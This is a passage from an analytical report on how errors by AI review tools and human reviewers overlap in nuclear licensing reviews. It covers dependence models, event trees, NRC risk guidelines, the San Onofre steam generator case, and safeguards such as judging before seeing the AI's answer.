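Shared documents can also make errors overlap, even when the check is careful. In the draft handbook's example, a man gives a tax firm a record of his expenses that is wrong but believable. The firm cannot detect the error, so its error is completely dependent on his. If he also prepares a return himself, his arithmetic mistakes and the firm's are independent.

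The handbook then supposes that he checks his own sums. Dependence is high if he adds a column from the top again, and low if he adds it from the bottom, though not zero, because he may mistake the same 3 for an 8 both times. If an instruction on the form is ambiguous, he will probably misread it the same way the next day, so dependence is high or complete.

In the pump-room example, the tool used an outdated temperature limit. A reviewer who recalculates the margin from the same outdated document gains nothing from the extra work, like the tax firm. The reviewer has to use the plant's current documents. An ambiguous licence condition is harder to deal with, because a reviewer may read the right document and still make the same mistake as the tool.

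The applicant and the regulator may also use similar AI models. The handbook advises analysts to assume more dependence between people with similar training, and two models may have been trained on much the same text, including public licensing documents. If the applicant's model writes a safety limit as though it were a normal operating value, a similar model used by the regulator may well miss the error.

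This is an inference, but the effect could be large. Suppose the regulator's tool misses 30 percent of the errors that people make in applications. If d between the two models were 0.5, the tool would miss 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 65 percent of the errors that the applicant's model makes. If a reviewer then overlooked half of what the tool missed, about 33 percent of the model's errors would get through, compared with 15 percent of the human errors.

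A regulator could test this by running its tool on drafts that contain known errors and were written by several models, then comparing the tool's miss rates across those models. Planting defects in old applications would not reveal the problem, because people wrote those applications. The test would also show how much an agency gains by having a second model check the first.

Errors can also overlap between successive human reviewers. THERP simplifies long sequences by assuming each task depends only on the one before it. Suppose a branch chief would miss 40 percent of deficiencies alone and has moderate dependence on the specialist. The chief then misses 49 percent of what the specialist missed. If the AI misses 30 percent of deficiencies and the specialist misses half of those, 7.3 percent get past all three (0.30 × 0.50 × 0.49). Multiplying the separate miss rates would give 2.4 percent.

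Even 7.3 percent may be too low if the chief reads the AI's summary as well as the specialist's draft, because THERP's shortcut leaves out the AI's direct influence on the chief. In Skitka's crew experiment, having a second person watch the same monitor made no measurable difference.

### The NRC's newer guidance

A THERP analyst can pick a level of dependence without saying exactly what causes it, but the NRC's newer guidance makes the analyst start from the causes. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021) lists five links between two failures: the same function or system, the same people, the same location, the same procedure, and closeness in time.

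Dependence is complete if both tasks use the same procedure, a fault in that procedure probably caused the first failure, and nobody has a chance to recover between the tasks. A close equivalent would be a reviewer relying on the same outdated document as the AI.

Otherwise, the analyst checks how the first failure could make the second task harder and looks up a value for each effect. A failure that leaves people with a biased view of the situation has a value of 0.05, or 0.10 if the situation has also become unfamiliar. A failure that leaves them with a plainly wrong view has a value of 0.30. The analyst can discount an effect for a stated reason, such as diverse cues that would correct the mistake. When information is lacking, the analyst defaults to the highest value.

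The values (d₁, d₂ and so on) then combine with the second task's own error probability:

P = 1 − (1 − N) × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × …

This is the THERP equation again, with d = 1 − (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × …. Because d is now calculated from identified causes, an agency can see what it could change.

This also helps with a gap in IDHEAS-ECA, which has no entry for reviewers who search less because the tool was silent. The earlier estimate of P for an unprompted search was 0.05. If the tool's silence biases the reviewer towards thinking the area is fine, P becomes 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.10. If it leaves the reviewer with a plainly wrong view, P becomes 1 − 0.95 × 0.70, or about 0.34.

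The second figure matches the earlier IDHEAS-ECA estimate for a misleading statement, because the NRC adapted the dependence values from the same tables. An analyst who has coded the AI's statement as misleading information has therefore already included the dependence, and adding it separately would count it twice.

Analysts can easily double count within the guidance too. A wrong view of the situation appears under the function, people and procedure links. The procedure link has a value of 0.35. An analyst who applied only the function link would get d = 0.30 and a joint miss rate of 0.13 in Radpour's example. One who applied all three would get d = 0.68 and a joint miss rate of 0.22, and would conclude that the tool does harm. The guidance includes a summary table to help analysts catch such repeats.

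The guidance's values have not been tested on people who use AI. Its highest value for a wrong view is 0.30 or 0.35, depending on the link, while the four experiments gave 0.35 to 0.54. An analyst using the guidance for a review should probably treat its high values as typical rather than as a worst case.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of factors and outcomes, with probabilities for how each affects the next. When an analyst learns one outcome, the network updates the probabilities of everything connected to it.

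The table of easy and hard deficiencies is a very small network. Before any check, a deficiency has a 20 percent chance of being hard. If the AI misses it, that chance rises to 47 percent, and the reviewer's miss probability rises from 0.20 to 0.33. If the AI finds it, the chance falls to 9 percent and the reviewer's miss probability falls to 0.14. The level of dependence between the AI's and the reviewer's errors follows from the shared factor, difficulty, so nobody has to choose it.

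*Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis* (Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, 2026) distinguishes three ways in which human failures can be linked. In sequential dependence, the first outcome determines whether the second task arises, as when an area wrongly placed in Bin 1 never reaches a specialist. In static causal dependence, both tasks share a factor such as a bad procedure, and the first failure is evidence that the factor is present. In dynamic causal dependence, the first failure changes the conditions for the second task, for instance by using up time or adding stress.

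In one worked example, a nuclear plant has lost all AC power and operators must open relief valves by hand. The operators first follow a procedure and then turn the valves, and both tasks depend on stress and teamwork. Communicating successfully during the first task is evidence that conditions are good. In the calculation, this evidence lowered the probability of poor teamwork from 0.438 to 0.430 and of high stress from 0.333 to 0.323. The probability of turning the wrong valve fell from 0.000457 to 0.000447.

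The reduction should be smaller than reported. Bayes' rule requires dividing by the probability of the observed success, which is 0.987 according to the paper's own figures, but the paper's calculation divides by 1. The corrected probabilities are 0.436 for poor teamwork and 0.327 for high stress, so observing a success lowers both probabilities, but only very slightly.

According to the same figures, a failure to communicate would have raised the probability of high stress from 0.33 to 0.79 and of poor teamwork from 0.44 to 0.60. A failure is much more informative than a success because it is rare and points to a cause. In a review, one wrong limit from the AI should likewise make an analyst suspect the tool's whole set of documents and every other figure that depends on them.

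The drawback is that a network needs the probability of each outcome under every combination of conditions, while THERP needs only one number for dependence. Cheng and colleagues could take these probabilities from an existing guidebook for plant operators. Nobody has tables of them for licensing reviewers, so a regulator would have to rely on expert judgement or build a network with very few factors.

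### When dependence lowers risk

According to Kichline and colleagues, current practice in human reliability analysis does not lower a task's error probability after success on the previous task. A relevant success between two failures can only remove the dependence between them. Cheng's network and THERP's original equations do lower the error probability after a success. In THERP's equations, it becomes N × (1 − d).

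Dependence between misses matters when a review has to catch several deficiencies. Suppose an application has two deficiencies and a reviewer misses each with probability 0.20. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing at least one is 36 percent and the chance of missing both is 4 percent. With high dependence, the chance of missing at least one falls to 28 percent and the chance of missing both rises to 12 percent. The average number of misses stays the same, but they cluster in fewer applications. This clustering reduces the risk of an accident if a single missed deficiency can cause one, but increases it if an accident requires both.

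Dependence can also be negative, meaning that one failure makes the next less likely. The draft handbook mentions people who take extra care after a mistake, but leaves such cases out of its model on the grounds that they are rare in nuclear plants. They may be more common in AI-assisted review. Bertović's trainees accepted fewer of the software's errors overall if they found one early.

A tool's strengths could also complement those of its users. Suppose it mostly misses errors of engineering judgement, which experienced reviewers find easily, so they overlook only 10 percent of the deficiencies it misses. In Radpour's example, the joint miss rate would then be 3 percent, half of what multiplying the two miss rates gives, and d would be −0.125. Yang and Park set negative estimates to zero. A regulator choosing between tools should keep the negative values, because they indicate that a tool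 finds deficiencies the regulator's own reviewers tend to miss.

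## From a missed deficiency to accident risk

A miss rate counts an unimportant missed deficiency the same as one that could disable an emergency pump. To judge how much a miss matters, an analyst works out how likely the deficiency is to get through the whole review, then uses the plant's probabilistic risk assessment to calculate how much the deficiency would raise accident risk.

### An event tree for one deficiency

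Analysts can model a review with the same kind of event tree they draw for pipe breaks. The initiating event is a deficiency in an application, such as the overheating pump room. The branch points are the AI check, the reviewer, the second reviewer and later inspection.

The values for the AI check and the first reviewer come from the stronger of the two hypothetical tools compared earlier (a = 0.10, h0 = 0.50, h1 = 0.05). With that tool, the miss rate was 0.095, compared with 0.20 unaided. A second reviewer, also hypothetical, would have a miss rate of 0.30 if independent of the first, or 0.40 if moderately dependent on the first.

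| AI check | Reviewer | Second reviewer | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags it (0.90) | Acts on the flag (0.95) | – | Found | 0.855 |
| Flags it (0.90) | Dismisses the flag (0.05) | Finds it (0.60) | Found | 0.027 |
| Flags it (0.90) | Dismisses the flag (0.05) | Misses it (0.40) | Escapes | 0.018 |
| Silent (0.10) | Finds it (0.50) | – | Found | 0.050 |
| Silent (0.10) | Misses it (0.50) | Finds it (0.60) | Found | 0.030 |
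| Silent (0.10) | Misses it (0.50) | Misses it (0.40) | Escapes | 0.020 |

The deficiency escapes with probability 0.018 + 0.020 = 0.038. In nearly half of these escapes, the tool correctly flags the deficiency but the reviewer dismisses the flag, so an agency that focused only on deficiencies the tool fails to flag would address only about half of the problem.

Assuming moderate dependence is optimistic if both reviewers have seen the AI's answer. With high dependence, the second reviewer misses 65% of what the first missed, and the escape probability rises to 0.062. Two people working independently without AI would both miss a deficiency with probability 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.060. Sharing the AI's answer could therefore cancel the benefit of a tool that halves the first reviewer's misses.

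That comparison makes the unaided pair look better than it is, because a second reviewer normally reads the first one's draft. With moderate dependence, the pair's probability of missing a deficiency would be 0.080, and the assisted process would be better even with high dependence. An analyst needs a value for dependence in both processes before declaring either one safer.

The tree also leaves out the screening error. In the earlier example, an area that needed proper review had a 0.036 chance of ending up in Bin 1, where nobody would examine it. Adding that branch at the start gives 0.036 + 0.964 × 0.038 = 0.073, almost double the original 0.038. Screening by staff alone would also need its own branch.

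Inspection comes after approval, so it can't stop the deficiency from reaching the plant, but it affects how long the deficiency stays there. Inspectors who prepare with the same AI summaries as the reviewers may overlook it for the same reason.

### What the deficiency does to the plant

Human errors usually enter a PRA as events during an accident. In the control-room example from Hunter and colleagues, the operators' failure to start emergency cooling counts only if the plant has already lost its normal and backup feedwater. A reviewer's failure to catch a deficiency happens years before any accident, and it enters the calculation by changing the probability that equipment will work.

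The analyst therefore identifies the equipment that the deficiency would disable and runs the PRA with and without that failure. Suppose that events requiring the emergency pump occur once in 100 reactor-years, and that the plant's other equipment fails to protect the core in 1 of every 1,000 such events. If a sound pump fails once in 100 demands, the frequency of core damage from this sequence is:

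0.01 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year

If the room always overheats and the pump always fails, the deficiency adds about 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year (0.01 × 1 × 0.001) to the core damage frequency (CDF).

The effect can be much larger if one wrong calculation applies to several rooms. Two independent pumps that each fail once in 100 demands fail together once in 10,000. A ventilation error affecting both pump rooms would make both pumps certain to fail. An analyst who entered the fault for only one pump would miss nearly all of the increase.

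The expected increase from the review's misses is:

expected increase = number of deficiencies × escape probability × increase in CDF from each

For one deficiency worth 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, the four versions of the review give:

| Review | Escape probability | Expected increase in CDF |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided, independent reviewers | 0.060 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Unaided, moderate dependence | 0.080 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
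| Assisted, moderate dependence | 0.038 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Assisted, high dependence | 0.062 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁷ |

These are averages over many applications. With an escape probability of 0.038, about one plant in 26 would run with the full increase of 10⁻⁵ and the others with none.

A tool can reduce the number of missed deficiencies and still increase accident risk. Suppose a set of applications contains 100 minor deficiencies, each of which adds 10⁻⁸ to accident risk if missed, and one serious deficiency that adds 10⁻⁵. If an unaided review misses 6 percent of both kinds, about six deficiencies escape and the expected increase in risk is 6.6 × 10⁻⁷. If a tool cuts the miss rate to 2 percent for minor deficiencies but raises it to 10 percent for serious ones, only about two deficiencies escape, but the expected increase is 1.02 × 10⁻⁶, over 50 percent higher. A trial with planted defects should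 therefore report results separately for serious deficiencies.

### The NRC's guidelines for changes in risk

The obvious yardstick is the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). It sets out how large an increase in risk the agency will normally consider when a plant's owner asks to change the licensing basis (the requirements and commitments behind the licence).

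| Increase in CDF per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Considers it; the increase is "very small" |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Considers it if the plant's total CDF is below 10⁻⁴ |
| Above 10⁻⁵ | Would not normally consider it |

The limits for large early releases, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby can leave, are one-tenth as high. The NRC calls all these limits approximate.

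The 2018 version, Revision 3, was still the latest in NRC's list of guides, *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, last updated in February 2026. The agency also relied on it in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a July 2026 proposed rule that would let owners use risk calculations to justify some changes without asking the agency first.

All four expected increases in the example count as "very small" under the NRC's guidelines. This is weak reassurance, because the NRC wrote those guidelines to judge changes to plants, not its own reviews. The NRC could miss a tenth of such deficiencies before the expected increase reached 10⁻⁶, the limit for "very small".

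A plant owner making a change must also comply with the regulations or request an exemption, keep adequate safety margins and several layers of protection, and monitor the effects. A missed deficiency can't meet these conditions, since nobody can monitor the effects of a fault they don't know about. The guidelines give a useful sense of scale, but an agency shouldn't treat them as an allowance for missed deficiencies.

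### Which inputs matter most

Sensitivity analysis varies one input at a time to see how much the result changes. The table's base case is the assisted review with moderate dependence, where the expected increase is 3.8 × 10⁻⁷. The ranges for h0 and h1 roughly cover the experimental results, and the other ranges are illustrative.

| Input | Starting value | Range | Expected increase (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|
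| Tool's miss rate (a) | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.30 | 2.9 to 7.4 |
| Reviewer's miss rate, AI silent (h0) | 0.50 | 0.41 to 0.79 | 3.4 to 5.0 |
| Reviewer's miss rate, AI flagged it (h1) | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.10 | 2.4 to 5.6 |
| Second reviewer's miss rate alone | 0.30 | 0.15 to 0.50 | 2.6 to 5.4 |
| Dependence between reviewers | Moderate | Zero to high | 2.9 to 6.2 |
| Increase in CDF from the deficiency | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ | 0.38 to 38 |

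The estimated accident risk depends far more on the severity of the deficiency than on anything about the review. But severity cancels out when an analyst compares two ways of reviewing the same deficiency, so the analyst can be much more confident in that comparison than in an estimate of either review's absolute risk.

The tool's miss rate is the most important review input, and a regulator can measure it without recruiting reviewers. The value of h0 matters less here only because this tool misses few deficiencies. If the tool missed 30 percent of deficiencies, the same range of h0 would give 6.3 to 10.9.

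Changing one input at a time can mislead when the inputs are linked. Halving the tool's misses gives 2.9 if nothing else changes, but 3.9 if reviewers respond by checking only what the tool flags, as in the earlier example.

Analysts usually estimate the combined uncertainty by giving every input a probability distribution, drawing thousands of random combinations and reporting the spread of results. Inputs that share a source have to vary together. Suppose both reviewers' miss rates come from the same table, and the true value is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. Any error in the table affects both reviewers, so the average joint miss rate is (0.01 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.13. Squaring the average miss rate of 0.3 would give 0.09, which is too low.

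An agency that saw only the figure of 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ would also miss that the assisted process can do worse than two independent unaided reviewers. It loses its advantage when d, the degree of dependence between its reviewers, exceeds 0.47. The four experiments on automated aids gave values of 0.35 to 0.54. They measured people's dependence on software, not on a colleague, but using their values here gives an expected increase of 5.2 to 6.4 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ for the unaided pair.

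The NRC distinguishes this kind of uncertainty about numbers from uncertainty about the model itself, such as whether THERP's equations describe reviewers at all. A third kind, completeness uncertainty, covers whatever the model leaves out. The missing Bin 1 branch is one example. An analyst can add that branch, but can't add one for something nobody has thought of.

### The San Onofre steam generators

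At San Onofre, a nuclear plant on the California coast, several people checked a computer's wrong answer and accepted it. No AI was involved. The plant's owner, Southern California Edison, had bought new steam generators from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. These are large vessels in which hot reactor water flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils the water around them.

On 31 January 2012, after 11 months of operation, a tube in Unit 3 leaked. The NRC reported an estimated dose to a member of the public of about 0.00005 millirem, against an annual limit of 100 millirem. Tests then showed that eight tubes were too weak to meet the requirements. They had been vibrating and wearing against one another.

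NRC's *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2013), an inspection report, traces the error to FIT-III, Mitsubishi's computer code for predicting the flow of steam and water around the tubes. An engineering standard gives the speed of flow in the gaps as:

gap velocity = approach velocity × P / (P − D)

D is the tube diameter, 0.75 inches, and P is the spacing between tube centres. The correct spacing was 1.0 inch, which multiplies the approach velocity by 4. FIT-III used 1.73 inches, measured in a different direction, which multiplies it by only 1.77. That mistake alone underestimates the velocity by a factor of 2.3. The NRC found that the code had underestimated velocities by a factor of 2.5 to 3 in the area that mattered.

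One Mitsubishi group ran FIT-III and another fed the results into a separate vibration code, but NRC inspectors found that nobody had verified that the figures met the design requirements. Both spacings appeared in a report that Edison approved in 2008. Edison's staff had questioned FIT-III's results in design meetings, and Mitsubishi's consultants had also raised concerns. Mitsubishi checked the velocities against those for its other steam generators, which it had also designed with FIT-III.

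An event tree would have shown that the comparison was worth little. Suppose that each of three checks would miss the error 30 percent of the time. If the checks were independent, the probability that all three would miss it is 0.027. With high dependence of each check on the one before, the probability is 0.127, and if all three relied on FIT-III's output, it is 0.30. This would have been a reason to run a calculation with a different code. Edison's specification had mentioned one, ATHOS, but allowed Mitsubishi to supply a new model instead. After the leak, ATHOS showed that some tubes had exceeded the stability limit.

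The tree would have missed other parts of what happened at San Onofre. In the tree, a problem counts as solved once someone finds it, but people at San Onofre raised the right doubts and then backed down. An analyst would need to add a branch for concerns that people raise but nobody resolves. Also, nobody had seen this kind of vibration in this type of steam generator, although a 1983 study had warned that the usual supports might not prevent it.

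The tree would not have predicted the consequences well either. Unit 2 had the same design error, but its tubes still met the strength requirements. According to T&D World's *SCE*, the same modelling error affected steam generators at four other plants, and none developed the instability.

The NRC's preliminary risk calculation shows how uncertain the last step can be. The NRC assumed that the weakened tubes had been in service for 172 days, half the operating period, because nobody knew when they had become too weak. It also assumed that a tube rupture was twice as likely as usual during that time. It used SPAR-H to estimate a 0.06 probability that operators would fail to prevent a tube rupture after a steam line break.

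For the 172 days, the calculated increases were 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ in the probability of core damage and 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ in the probability of a large early release. The second increase is larger because a broken tube can also release radioactive material in accidents that would have damaged the core anyway. The NRC provisionally rated the Unit 3 finding as having low to moderate safety significance.

Most of the calculated risk came from the NRC's assumption that the rupture frequency doubled, which it called a reasonable estimate but had not derived from any analysis. If the agency had assumed a tenfold rise, its figure for large early releases would have been about 1.9 × 10⁻⁶. Its sensitivity cases for earthquakes and fires raised its original figure to at most 5.9 × 10⁻⁷, so the rupture frequency, which it did not vary, mattered more than the earthquake and fire assumptions.

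Edison closed both units permanently in June 2013. Accident risk calculations do not include the loss of a power station, so a regulator or owner that also cares about such losses has to estimate them separately.

### When the regulator is not the first reviewer

San Onofre also shows how the tree changes when the regulator's review is missing. Edison replaced the generators under 10 CFR 50.59, which lets owners make certain changes without prior NRC approval. The NRC Office of the Inspector General later investigated the agency's oversight of the replacement, and its report, *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process*, lists "missed opportunities" during a 2009 inspection.

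The rule proposed in July 2026 would let owners approve more changes themselves. A change would qualify if it added less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year to core damage frequency and less than 5 × 10⁻⁸ to the frequency of large early releases, and if it preserved safety margins and layers of protection. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) supports the general approach but warns that owners would get little guidance on judging the last two conditions. It recommends that early NRC audits concentrate on them.

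Converted to annual rates, the NRC's figures for San Onofre are about 5 × 10⁻⁷ for core damage, which is at the proposed limit, and 6 × 10⁻⁷ for large early releases, which is twelve times the limit for those releases. The NRC could calculate these figures only because it knew about the fault. An owner who trusted FIT-III would have had no reason to calculate an increase in risk.

Another part of the proposal would let owners change some calculation methods without prior review if the NRC had approved their programme for validating models. The agency argues that computing has improved greatly since it wrote the existing rule in 1999, and that needing approval discourages owners from adopting better tools. A validation programme that required comparison with independent data might have caught the FIT-III error, but one that accepted agreement with earlier FIT-III designs would have missed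 it.

### What a rough model can still rank

Critics can fairly object that such models omit most of the kinds of factors that caused San Onofre. The NRC accepts that analysts cannot explicitly assess how organisational performance influences plant risk. A regulator under pressure to approve applications quickly might ignore a concern even though its event tree counts that concern as a successful detection.

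An incomplete model can still help an agency choose between safeguards. The table compares four changes to an assisted review in which both reviewers see the AI's answer. The stronger tool is the one in the event tree, and the weaker tool is the other one from the earlier comparison (a = 0.30, h0 = 0.60).

| Change | Escape probability, stronger tool | Escape probability, weaker tool |
|---|---|---|
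| None | 0.062 | 0.140 |
| Halve the tool's misses | 0.047 | 0.086 |
| Cut dismissed correct flags from 5 to 1 percent | 0.038 | 0.122 |
| Keep the AI's answer from the second reviewer (moderate dependence) | 0.038 | 0.086 |
| Add a third reviewer who sees the AI's answer (high dependence) | 0.040 | 0.091 |

Hiding the AI's answer from the second reviewer is best or joint best with either tool, and it needs no extra staff. Getting reviewers to act on correct flags works just as well with the stronger tool but does little with the weaker one. These rankings don't depend on how much the deficiency adds to core damage frequency, which is the most uncertain number in the calculation.

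They do depend on having the right branches. If an analyst at Mitsubishi had treated the comparison with earlier steam generators as an independent check, the model would have ranked it as a valuable safeguard. Before calculating anything, an analyst should therefore ask what each check relies on and whether someone who finds a problem has the authority to stop the approval.

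## Designing and monitoring the review to catch AI errors

Hiding the AI's answer from the second reviewer worked well in the event tree because the tree was built on the assumption that people judge more independently when they have not seen the answer. Researchers have tested that assumption, along with several other safeguards. Most of the safeguards reduce one kind of error but not another.

Stein proposes the fullest set of measures for nuclear regulators: independent checks, stated uncertainty, links to evidence, regular review without AI, and personal accountability backed by monitoring of reviewers' behaviour. Stein reports no trial of these measures in a licensing review.

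### A first judgement before the AI's answer

The obvious remedy for anchoring and reduced searching is to make reviewers record their own findings before the system shows them the tool's.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight saw it only after recording a provisional diagnosis, which they could then change.

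When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its output from the start reported that finding 71 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who made their own judgment first. On the findings with the most reliable answers, those who judged first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66 percent versus 62) and less accurate when it was right (94 percent versus 96). At face value, these figures mean that judging first would raise overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong in more than a third of cases. But with so few radiologists, the differences could be due to chance.

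The second group used the AI surprisingly little. They changed 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, about 5 percent of those that disagreed with the AI's. They avoided many of its mistakes but also lost most of its help.

The stronger of the two hypothetical tools shows what this could cost a regulator. Reviewers who see its output from the start miss 9.5 percent of deficiencies. Reviewers working alone miss 38 percent of the deficiencies that the tool misses and 18 percent of those it flags. If they search first and then dismiss a share s of the correct flags that point to something they overlooked, their miss rate is:

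0.10 × 0.38 + 0.90 × 0.18 × s

If reviewers who judge first accept every late flag, they miss only 3.8 percent. If they dismiss 95 percent of the late flags, as the radiologists did with disagreements in general, they miss 19 percent, almost as many as the 20 percent they would miss with no tool. Judging first beats seeing the output from the start only if reviewers dismiss less than about 35 percent of late flags. The physicians in Chanda's study, who also answered first, rejected 36 percent of the correct answers that contradicted their own. A regulator that has reviewers judge first should therefore also require a written reason for each dismissed flag, and have someone else read the reasons.

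*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 70 US physicians to get an opinion from a customised GPT-4 either before or after forming their own. Physicians scored 85 percent when the AI went first and 82 percent when it went second, compared with 75 percent using conventional resources alone. The difference between the two orders was not significant overall, but the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's answers, and the model alone scored nearly 90 percent. The trial therefore shows that people who judge first may lose some of the benefit of a good tool, but it provides little evidence on how well judging first protects against a bad answer.

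The model also anchored on the physicians' diagnoses, although it was instructed to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's notes. In a sample of cases where it had those notes, its answer included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent where it did not have them. A regulator can avoid this by running the tool before the reviewer types anything and withholding the output until the reviewer has finished.

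Other prompts that force people to think have a mixed record. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews this research, concludes that in one-off decisions they reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But it cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such prompts failed, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work on language-model errors suggesting that such prompts, for example telling users to read the material first, may even make the bias worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists gave their own first judgement only slightly more weight than the AI's advice in their final assessment.

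If a busy reviewer enters "no findings" just to unlock the AI tool, the first judgement becomes a formality. The radiologists' form was pre-filled with "no" for every finding. A regulator's form should start blank and require reviewers to list the figures they compared, so that an untouched form cannot be mistaken for a judgement.

### Links to sources and stated limits

A link from each AI finding to its source lets a reviewer check the finding without searching for the evidence. Stein wants every finding tied to a specific requirement, technical standard, document or factual claim. These links would also help an agency trace shared errors. If someone discovers that the tool used an outdated temperature limit, the agency can list every other finding that relied on the same document.

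Links can also create false confidence. In the CORA study, physicians took a relevant-looking passage as support for a wrong answer. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. With a link to a 900-page safety report, checking would probably take too much effort. A useful link would open at the right paragraph and show the document's date, its revision and whether a later version has replaced it. In the pump-room example, showing whether the document had been replaced would expose the error.

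Links cannot help reviewers find something the tool failed to mention. The output should therefore list which chapters the tool compared and which it did not, so that reviewers don't mistake a chapter it skipped for one in which it found nothing. Adding this list would take some development time but hardly any reviewing time.

The next safeguard is to state the tool's uncertainty clearly. Stein recommends prominently showing the tool's confidence, assumptions and known limits, and how close a result is to a threshold. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report for the US Air Force, makes a similar recommendation and notes that most research on explaining AI serves developers more than users.

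Fogliato's experiment suggests that how an AI presents its findings matters as much as the findings themselves. The AI showed its confidence in every finding as a percentage and added a red triangle at 60 percent or more. Radiologists who saw this from the start reported 20 percent of the findings rated between 55 and 59 percent, but 48 percent of those rated between 60 and 65. The AI's confidence differed little between the two groups of findings, so the triangle probably caused most of the jump. A green "requirement met" label beside a margin of one degree could similarly sway a licensing reviewer. The tool should show the margin first and leave the verdict to the reviewer.

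General warnings did not stop Skitka's students or Bertović's trainees from accepting wrong output. A standard disclaimer under every answer is the easiest warning to add, but it is also the one reviewers can most easily ignore. A specific warning, such as a note that the tool often confuses safety limits with operating ranges, at least gives the reviewer something definite to check.

### Named responsibility

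Stein would make the person who approves an AI finding clearly responsible for its accuracy, so that reviewers don't assume someone else has checked the AI.

The evidence on accountability depends on who the participants are. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a later test in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat, using an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less accurate aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable.

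Imposed accountability made no significant difference to the airline pilots in the study by Mosier and colleagues, and pilots resemble licensing reviewers more than the students do. Perhaps professionals who already expect to answer for their work gain little from being told that they must.

What people are accountable for may matter more. The students who improved were accountable for accuracy or for their overall performance. A reviewer whose manager asks mainly about the deadline is accountable for meeting it. Stein warns that rules requiring independent review will not be enough if people who challenge the AI are penalised through schedule pressure or damage to their reputation. The proposed remedy is to have reviewers record their doubts, the alternative explanations they considered and any disagreements with the tool.

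These records take a few minutes per finding, but they become a formality if reviewers can paste in the tool's reasoning. An auditor could test for this by asking a reviewer to explain a randomly chosen past decision without the tool.

### Practice with failures

In 2003, US Patriot missile crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three people. According to a later analysis summarised by Stein, the crews had trusted the system's target classifications too much, and their training had put too little emphasis on checking them. Stein concludes that an organisation's training and culture can make oversight ineffective even when it is formally in place.

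In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether people learn to check automation by seeing it fail. They had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that announced and diagnosed faults. They excluded one student who did not follow the instructions. They told all the students that the aid could fail. During training, half the students also worked through ten faults, two of which the aid missed.

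In the test, the aid worked correctly nine times and then failed to report a fault. Of the students who had experienced failures in training, 18 percent overlooked the fault, compared with 80 percent of those who had only been warned. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, 18 percent of the first group and 22 percent of the second overlooked it. The second group had apparently learned as much from one failure during the test as the first group had from training, though each percentage is based on only about ten people.

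The benefit did not extend to wrong advice. When the aid gave a false diagnosis for the last fault, 74 percent of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. An earlier study by the same team found the reverse. Students who had seen false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not monitor the system more closely while the aid was silent.

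*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the field, states that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This fits the experimental results if "prevent" means "eliminate". In Skitka's study, for example, explaining the bias to students reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

A regulator should therefore train reviewers with examples of both AI omissions and wrong statements, from the kinds of documents they review. A half-day session with ten old sections, four of them containing AI errors, would be fairly cheap. The regulator would need to repeat it with new examples, because people who remember last year's errors will look for those. Stein would also include knowledge of the tool's weak points in reviewers' formal qualifications, just as users of a safety-analysis code have to understand its limits.

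### Periodic review without AI

Having reviewers work without the tool at regular intervals is meant to preserve their ability to catch its errors. The evidence on skill loss is mixed, but unaided reviews also provide current values of h for comparison.

If the tool cuts reviewing time by 30 percent, doing one section in 20 without it would reduce the overall saving to 28.5 percent, which seems a small loss in return for both benefits. The agency also has to keep its older search tools, data and written procedures in working order. Stein calls this an "AI-off capability".

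The exercise is worth little if managers choose easy sections for it or nobody assesses the results. A better rule would be to select the sections at random and have a colleague compare the reviewer's findings with the tool's saved output. The comparison would show what the reviewer found and the tool missed, and vice versa.

### Planted defects in live work

Stein recommends periodic blind tests, in which reviewers don't know which errors are deliberate. This avoids the extra care that people may take in an announced trial.

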